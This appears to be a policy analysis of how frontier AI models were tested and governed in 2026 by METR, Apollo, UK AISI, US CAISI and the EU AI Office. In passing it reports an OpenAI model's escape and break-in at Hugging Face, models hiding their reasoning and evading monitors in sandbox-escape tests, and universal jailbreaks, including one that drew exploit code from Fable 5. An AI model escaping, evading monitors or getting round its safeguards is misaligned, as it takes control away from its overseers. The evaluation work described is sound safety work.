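Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts on AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, while each of the other models failed all ten of theirs. Ten failures in ten attempts are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent. If Mythos Preview and one of the others were equally good, all three successes would have gone to Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten. The results are therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than any particular rival, though they show conclusively that it could complete the attack under those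 conditions.

One verified success shows that something is possible, but a failure can have many explanations. The calculation above accounts only for bad luck, and it assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. If a bug in the tester's software stops the model at step four, every attempt will fail for the same reason, whether there are 20 or 2,000. Someone may later build better tools around the model or find a prompt that works. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

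A success can also be misleading if the mock network was too easy or the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. But a tester can usually check for this by reading the record of that attempt, whereas checking a failure means thinking of everything the tester did not try.

### Who the independent evaluators are

The main argument for independent evaluators is that a developer testing its own model has little commercial reason to keep trying to elicit a dangerous capability after many failed attempts. Independent evaluators are distinct from government testers, such as AISI, and from the state-licensed auditors that some lawmakers have proposed.

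METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. Most of its income comes from donations, mainly from foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it access to models and large amounts of free use. METR is therefore financially independent of the companies but still relies on their goodwill, because a developer could stop providing access.

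METR's access varies from one project to the next. For a report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report. This gave METR more independence than it had in its work on Claude Opus 5.5, where Anthropic could review and edit the text. Even so, when companies can block the disclosure of evidence, readers may be unable to check a report's conclusions.

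Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It started with philanthropic money, including a grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations. It is also setting up a separate team to build products for monitoring AI agents. Selling products and services gives an evaluator more reason to stay on good terms with potential customers, but Apollo has introduced governance rules meant to keep it to its mission.

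The biology trial also received part of its funding from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers had registered their main analysis beforehand, which limits how far anyone could have steered the result.

### What the EU code requires

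By default, the code requires signatories to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

The developer must give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while working) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and results without their express permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test. The rules on external evaluation do not give evaluators a right to publish their results.

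There are two exceptions. The first applies if the developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. It can then proceed without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared, or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The new model must raise no materially different scenario for harm, show at most immaterial gains on light benchmarks, and have no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

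This exception saves effort on minor updates, but it relies on benchmark comparisons, which are least reliable for frontier models. When two models score close to full marks, equal scores do not show equal ability, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. To reduce this risk, the code requires up-to-date benchmarks and a safety margin for measurement error. However, the developer makes the comparison itself, so it initially decides whether an independent evaluator needs to examine the model.

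### How often outsiders test, and how deeply

Outside testing is now fairly routine at the leading American companies. Apollo Research reports that it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025, though it does not define "major". One of its job advertisements described test campaigns every couple of weeks. In 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 included a test by the outside group Sequitur Research of how much simulated laboratory work the model could do unaided.

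Much independent evaluation covers only one risk, one model version or one part of a company's argument. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, for instance, dealt only with the section on automated research. In a more searching exercise in March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has been careful in describing such work, saying in an earlier statement that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

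Part of the problem is that these trials are slow. The biology trial cost 1.9 million dollars, about as much as a leading question set, but it took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during the trial. The essay for METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any one release, to check whether the quick tests are still informative. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it would not help with a model whose weights anyone can download.

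In September 2026 Apollo Research also argued that testing only the finished model could not have caught the escape that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside the companies, with the same access as employees, and to publish their assessments. Apollo would presumably gain business from this, but its point about timing holds, because a test of the finished model cannot prevent harm the model does earlier.

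## Government testing bodies in the UK, the US and the EU

Government testers don't depend on donors or customers for their income, and some can use classified knowledge that private evaluators may not see. The British and American bodies still need developers to give them the models. The EU's AI Office can legally demand a model, but it seems to have done much less testing than the other two.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
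|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Basis for testing | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | AI Act |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | About €9 million for outside technical help, tendered in 2025 |
| Leadership and staff | Two directors and a team of in-house researchers | Acting director and a small staff, with recent departures | More than 125 people in 2025, across all its work |
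| Unreleased models | Tests them when developers agree | Tests them, often with safeguards reduced | Can demand access; no publicly known test |
| Main subjects | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards, human influence | National security, including cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks | Systemic risks under the AI Act |
| Publication | Regular reports | Stopped in June 2026 | No known test results for a named model |
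| After a bad result | Tells the developer and ministers | Tells the developer and other agencies | The Commission can act against the model |

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the UK government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute is a directorate of the science department, so its staff answer to a minister, unlike those of an independent regulator. The same department promotes the British AI industry.

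AISI is well funded for a government testing body. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly 80 million dollars for AISI. Five trials like the one with 153 novices would use up nearly all of CAISI's annual allocation, while AISI could pay for about forty.

The latest British Budget added £500 million for purposes including frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government has not announced how much of this AISI will receive.

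The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, when developers can still fix them without disrupting customers. They also note that it has attracted strong technical staff even though private companies pay more.

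### AISI's recent findings

AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview shows why testers need access more than once. The April version failed the "Cooling Tower" range, but a newer version succeeded a month later. A government that had tested only the April version would have missed that success.

In another 2026 evaluation, the AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which developers host themselves. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

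A government can use this gap to estimate roughly how long it has to prepare. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but no developer can take back open weights once people have downloaded them. If the gap of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, open models with similar skills would appear between August and November 2026. They may well take longer, because Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws.

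AISI also tests safeguards. Its staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. Finding one took them minutes in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, about 40 times as long, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

That would discourage a casual user but probably not an organised group, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with less persistent users. AISI still got round the safeguards of every system it tested.

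Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs that a model is cheating, hiding an ability or planning something harmful. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

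In a further experiment, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain a program. Recent models were more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. This is evidence about the models' ability to evade a monitor, but it does not show whether they would try unprompted, since they were following instructions.

The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a May report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight might weaken. The December results suggest that some of this weakening has begun, and AISI concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Losing visible reasoning would make a failed test harder to interpret, because it is one of the few places where a tester might notice that a model was holding back.

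### The American testing centre

The US body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed the same unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

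OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in August 2024. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan.

The agreements allow government evaluators to test models before and after release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The total doesn't show how many different models CAISI tested or how thoroughly it tested them.

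Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which makes the results much easier to interpret. If a normal version refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, the tester cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. A version without safeguards also shows roughly what an attacker would have after a successful jailbreak.

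CAISI can call on other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The taskforce began in November 2024 with the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members contribute experts and equipment, and they work together to develop new tests and assess risks.

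The TRAINS taskforce makes up for part of CAISI's small budget and gives it access to experts with classified knowledge, which money alone could not provide. A tester must know the correct answer to a question about nuclear weapon design to judge a model's response, and much of that knowledge is secret. The Energy Department's laboratories employ people cleared to know it, and the agreements with developers permit testing in classified settings. TRAINS also covers conventional military capabilities, which are not among the four risks that the EU code specifies.

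### The order to stop publishing

Until the middle of 2026, CAISI published some of its results. In September 2025 it reported on weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the unit as concerns about national security grew. Later that month Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

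There is a reasonable security argument for secrecy. A foreign intelligence service could use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to learn which model is most worth stealing, or which kinds of system the model can already break into. Budd (2026) accepts part of this argument in a letter that mentions the theft of American technology, the poisoning of training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

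He objected that researchers build on open findings, and that CAISI's reports gave American businesses public evidence about the risks of Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

Budd's objection is strongest for models like DeepSeek's. Anyone can download them and repeat many of the tests, so withholding the results protects very little. Secrecy is easier to justify for an unreleased American model, but CAISI could still publish part of what it finds. AISI, for example, reported how often Mythos Preview completed its attack ranges, which was useful to policymakers and of little practical help to an attacker.

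Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In November ABC News reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

### Who runs CAISI now

In April 2026 the US government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

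Control also seems to be moving from the Commerce Department to the White House. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Budd had written to both officials in June, and Lutnick had invited them to help manage CAISI about six months before the report. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

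In November, two former officials described to the Associated Press a looser arrangement in which CAISI officials would report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could politicise the findings, or that CAISI might soften them to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

A better-funded CAISI might run better tests and still find it harder to report a result that the president or a large company disliked. The halt to publication makes this more worrying because outsiders could not compare the White House's announcements with CAISI's original reports.

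### The EU's AI Office

AISI and CAISI test models to find out what they can do, whereas the AI Office supervises developers and has to decide whether they have met their duties. It starts with the developers' own reports. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a model itself if the information it has collected is not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Act therefore does not require routine government testing before release.

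In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 people in the AI Office, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical staff. Only some of them work on the safety of general-purpose models, because the office also supports European AI companies and coordinates national authorities, among other tasks.

The scientific panel has places for up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They can advise the AI Office on whether to classify a model as posing systemic risk, and help it develop tests. The panel can also send the "qualified alert" that may lead the Commission to designate a model or investigate it. An alert must set out the facts and the reasons for suspicion. The panel must ask the Commission to request any information it needs from a developer.

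This arrangement probably works better for models that are already public. A university expert can test a released model and notice that it is unexpectedly good at designing toxins, but would normally know nothing about an unreleased model unless the developer or the Commission shared information.

The Commission can also pay outsiders to test models on its behalf, and Article 92 allows it to appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, for an evaluation. In 2025 the AI Office issued a tender worth about nine million euros for technical help with risks such as CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. METR has a contract to advise the AI Office, which differs from testing a particular model for it.

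The AI Office does not appear to have published a capability test of any named frontier model. Its best-known action under its new powers is still sending information requests in August. It may have done more in private, since it must protect trade secrets and would have good reason to keep an investigation confidential.

A supervisor needs enough skill to recognise a bad test, though it does not need to repeat every test. If a developer reports that its model failed a hacking test, the AI Office has to judge whether the developer tried hard enough to make the model succeed. If the office could not rerun the test, it would have to rely on the developer's answers or on an outside evaluator the developer had chosen.

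### After a bad result

AISI can only tell the developer what it found and warn ministers, but its warnings can have an effect. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They thought, with great uncertainty, that AI "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this passage to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) reproduces it in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The letter also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

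At the same hearing, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on several principles, including independent checks on developers. AISI had got the government's attention within a day, but Burnham could only ask the companies to be transparent and offer them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

CAISI has no enforcement powers of its own either, but it belongs to a government that has shown it will act suddenly. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos-class models, including Claude Fable 5. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, this amounted to a ban on everyone, because Anthropic could not quickly separate American users from foreign ones and some of the people who built and maintained the models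 were foreign nationals.

The cause of the order is disputed. Some observers blamed Anthropic's decision to share powerful versions of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, which is unrelated to any test result. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the administration had lifted the restrictions by August.

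The episode could still make developers more cautious with CAISI. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. Developers give a voluntary tester better access when they don't fear the consequences, so AISI's lack of power may be one reason companies have cooperated with it. But a tester without power can do little when a developer ignores its findings. The AI Office has the opposite problem, because a company that fears a fine may hand over only what the law requires.

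### Sharing across borders

Evaluators in different countries can share testing methods fairly easily. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including in the US, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. In May 2026 AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share research findings and collaborate on evaluation methods, and in June the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on working together, according to the AI Security Institute. Burnham has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

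Unreleased models are much more sensitive. In 2024 the British institute (AISI) and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. Google DeepMind and Microsoft now have agreements with both bodies. But nearly all the companies that matter most to AISI are American, so the US government has a way to cut off AISI's access.

In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report recounted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and added, "Because they’re American companies". Cairncross, who heads the office, was also helping to manage CAISI.

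Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and made it available only to some American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The American argument has some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws in government networks puts those networks at risk as soon as anyone else has it. But AISI spends about eight times as much as CAISI, and the flaws it finds in a model before release would also affect American users. If the developer releases the model as soon as the American review ends, AISI's tests will come too late for the developer to fix those flaws before release. By withholding the model from one of its closest allies to protect its networks, the US would lose a second, better-funded examination.

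In October the administration reversed its position. Developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the US government, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters account of a *Telegraph* report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The delay was probably longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced on 1 September.

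No publicly known American request now stops developers from sharing models with AISI, but what the rules allow is less clear. The White House completed a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the sharing of models with foreign governments among the points it left unclear. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes access to frontier models in general as fragmented, with companies deciding case by case.

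Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access to models and do more other work, such as setting requirements for British testing companies and researching ways to identify and trace AI agents. This would be a sensible precaution against another interruption in access, but it would not replace early access, which let AISI find flaws for developers to fix before release.

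Neither the September request nor its reversal, as the press reported them, mentioned the AI Office. A developer that sells a model in the EU must answer the Commission whatever the White House prefers, so it could receive conflicting instructions from two governments. If it offers the model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the Commission's claim is much weaker, unless the developer also sells in the EU a version built on the same pre-training run.

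## The 2026 US executive order and its classified test

CAISI's test results give a model no official status. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created an official status called "covered frontier model" and authorized the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models receive it. Ten days later, the administration used a separate power, export control, to force two Anthropic models off the market. Much of the debate since then has been about how voluntary the order's scheme can be when the government also has that power.

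### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gives three officials until 1 August (60 days) to build a classified test and a voluntary scheme around it. They are the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary), acting through the NSA's director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

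The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold at which a model should become a covered frontier model. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result.

Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered
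- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

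| Decision | Who makes it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the test and the voluntary scheme | Treasury, the NSA (for the Secretary of War) and CISA (for Homeland Security) | The National Cyber Director (for the White House chief of staff), the president's science and technology adviser, and NIST (for the Commerce Department) |
| Which models are covered | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science and technology adviser, CISA's director, and others from the Department of War as appropriate |

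The Commerce Department has a say in the design of the test, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about which models are covered, so CAISI, which is part of Commerce, has no guaranteed role in that decision. In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center doubts that the agencies with larger roles are ready for them. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI.

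The order does not define a trusted partner and, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out, sets no limit on how long the partners can have a model to themselves. If a developer planned to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October, it could give the government access from 1 September, but the order does not determine whether everyone else would get the model later in October, a year later or never. Press reports that describe a 30-day review before public release therefore omit the stage in which trusted partners have the model before the public does.

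### What the test leaves out

The order's test covers only hacking, one of the four risks the EU code specifies. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at hacking, would not reach the threshold. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, so the government may still find out about such a model, but it has no official category for it.

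Loss of control overlaps with hacking, because a model that escapes may have to break into other systems, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face. A benchmark of hacking skill measures whether a model could do this when told to, but it gives little evidence of whether the model would try unprompted or deceive the people in charge of it.

The order's scope is narrow partly because Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills helped motivate it. The Congressional Research Service also sees a broader shift from AI safety, which Biden's order focused on, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

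Outsiders cannot judge how good the test is, even for cyber capabilities, because they do not know whether the NSA counts one success in 16 attempts as a pass, what tools it gives the model, or whether it switches off the model's safeguards. Each of these choices can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

### Why the 90-day draft was cut

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a May draft of the order that called for developers to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Trump dropped the draft after raising concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center. The Center also cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, helped persuade him to hold off. Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was shortened to 30 days.

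The final text changed the period between the government first seeing a model and its release from a minimum of 90 days to a maximum of 30. It also ended the period at release to trusted partners instead of release to the public. If only the partners had access for more than two months, the public could still wait more than 90 days after the government first saw the model.

The industry had a practical reason to object to 90 days. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days apart. Under the draft, it would have had to hand over Mythos 5.2 by 11 August, three weeks before it released Mythos 5.1. But 30 days is only long enough for quick tests. It may be adequate for simulated cyber ranges, but it is too short for a human uplift trial like the one with 153 novices.

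### The June export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable, the general-use version, had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, issued under its power to control exports of sensitive technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic complied by cutting off all users' access to them.

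The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Brennan Center likewise attributes the directive to a tip from another company. This makes the Amazon explanation more likely than the one about the South Korean telecommunications company, though both could be true.

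Anthropic essentially argued that the jailbreak gave attackers no uplift, because they could already do the same things with other models. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks, so a general rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

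These were the company's own tests, and the government does not appear to have published its evidence. Officials could reasonably have worried more about what else the technique might make the model do, three days after its public release, than about the flaws in Amazon's report. But the recall looks hard to justify given Anthropic's account of what happened next. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI then tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, a quieter request for a fix might have been enough.

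The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, after a 19-day shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work with Anthropic in those weeks as an effort to "analyze and approve" the model.

The dispute also showed that there was no agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

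### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the White House intervened in OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to offer the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

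OpenAI complied the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got access. OpenAI did not name them but described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which may mean merely that it sent officials a list. According to the press accounts, the government approved the organisations. If so, officials were deciding who could use a commercial product.

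On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release. The classified test was not due until August, so the model had no official threshold to meet. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. By early August, De Mooy had counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access to frontier models and had found no published criteria for choosing them.

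### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies had already commented on a draft. The next day officials showed the final version to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so what the public knows about it comes from people describing it from memory.

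Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on several of these people, reports the following:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either of these criteria.
- Open models are outside the framework, which also rules out any reading that would restrict them once they are public.
- During the 30 days, models stay in high-security environments, only some employees have access, and detailed logs record who used them.
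- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Companies should preferably submit models that are close to release.

If this account is right, the framework's definition is vaguer and potentially broader than the order's. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's hacking test does not cover. One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Such a definition might work for three or four leading developers, but a smaller company would have trouble predicting whether its next model was covered.

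The security rules respond to a real danger, since a government that collects details of the most capable models becomes a target for spies. The preference for nearly finished models lets testers examine what customers will get, including the safeguards, but it leaves the developer at most a few weeks to fix any serious problem they find before the planned release.

The exclusion of open models is a larger gap. AISI found that the best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, so a model that anyone can download could match a covered model within a year without ever being reviewed. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers would have little reason to volunteer for review anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the consultant Joseph Hoefer argues that the framework was never the right tool for those models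 and that restricting their use is a separate fight. His argument does not apply to open American models, whose developers could give the government access before release, the only time a review of open weights can prevent harm.

Sources also told Axios that the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner, and no full text appears to have leaked since.

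### How later releases were handled

GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the finished framework. OpenAI had slowed its release in August to do more safety testing, after its own evaluations pointed to "Critical" hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the government looked at the model before its release on 3 September and asked for no changes. OpenAI released it first to organisations in its own access programme and soon afterwards to paying customers, blocking the most advanced cyber capabilities for both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the launch only in terms of the company's own threshold and safeguards and does not mention a federal review.

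Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to all users on 9 November. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply through the company's verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). There seems to be no public account of whether the government reviewed these models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 before release.

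The government does not appear to have publicly named any covered frontier model. The lack of news since September could mean that reviews now go smoothly, that companies accept changes without announcing them, or that some models never go through a review.

### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It says that no single step amounts to a licence, but that the steps together do, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The centre leans left, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute made a similar criticism. He told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than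 Biden's approach.

Anthropic had also come under pressure in February, when the Defense Department designated it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies deny that this dispute was connected to the export controls. Even if they are right, another company could easily conclude that refusing this government could hurt its business.

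The administration says that the scheme is voluntary, as the order states, and that it is working with industry to implement it. Some of the evidence supports this. Developers had been giving CAISI early access for nearly two years before the order, and Brockman's account of Astra describes a review with no conditions attached. The Next Web concludes from the same facts that nobody withheld approval because the review did not offer any.

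A licence normally involves a legal duty to get permission, a standard for granting it, an official who can refuse, and a penalty for going ahead without it. The known cases have some of these features but never all of them:

| Model | What the government did | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Imposed binding export controls three days after release, then lifted them | A product recall |
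| GPT-5.6, June and July | Asked for a limited launch, then cleared a broad one | Permission, without a legal duty to get it |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Looked at the model and asked for no changes, according to OpenAI | A consultation |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | Not publicly known | Unclear |

"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI waited for a government decision it had not wanted, and when it agreed to wait, Fable 5 was still offline by government order. There is too little evidence since then to apply the label to the whole system. A clear test would be for a developer to release a covered model over the government's objection. If the developer faced no consequences, the scheme would be voluntary in practice, but no developer is known to have tried.

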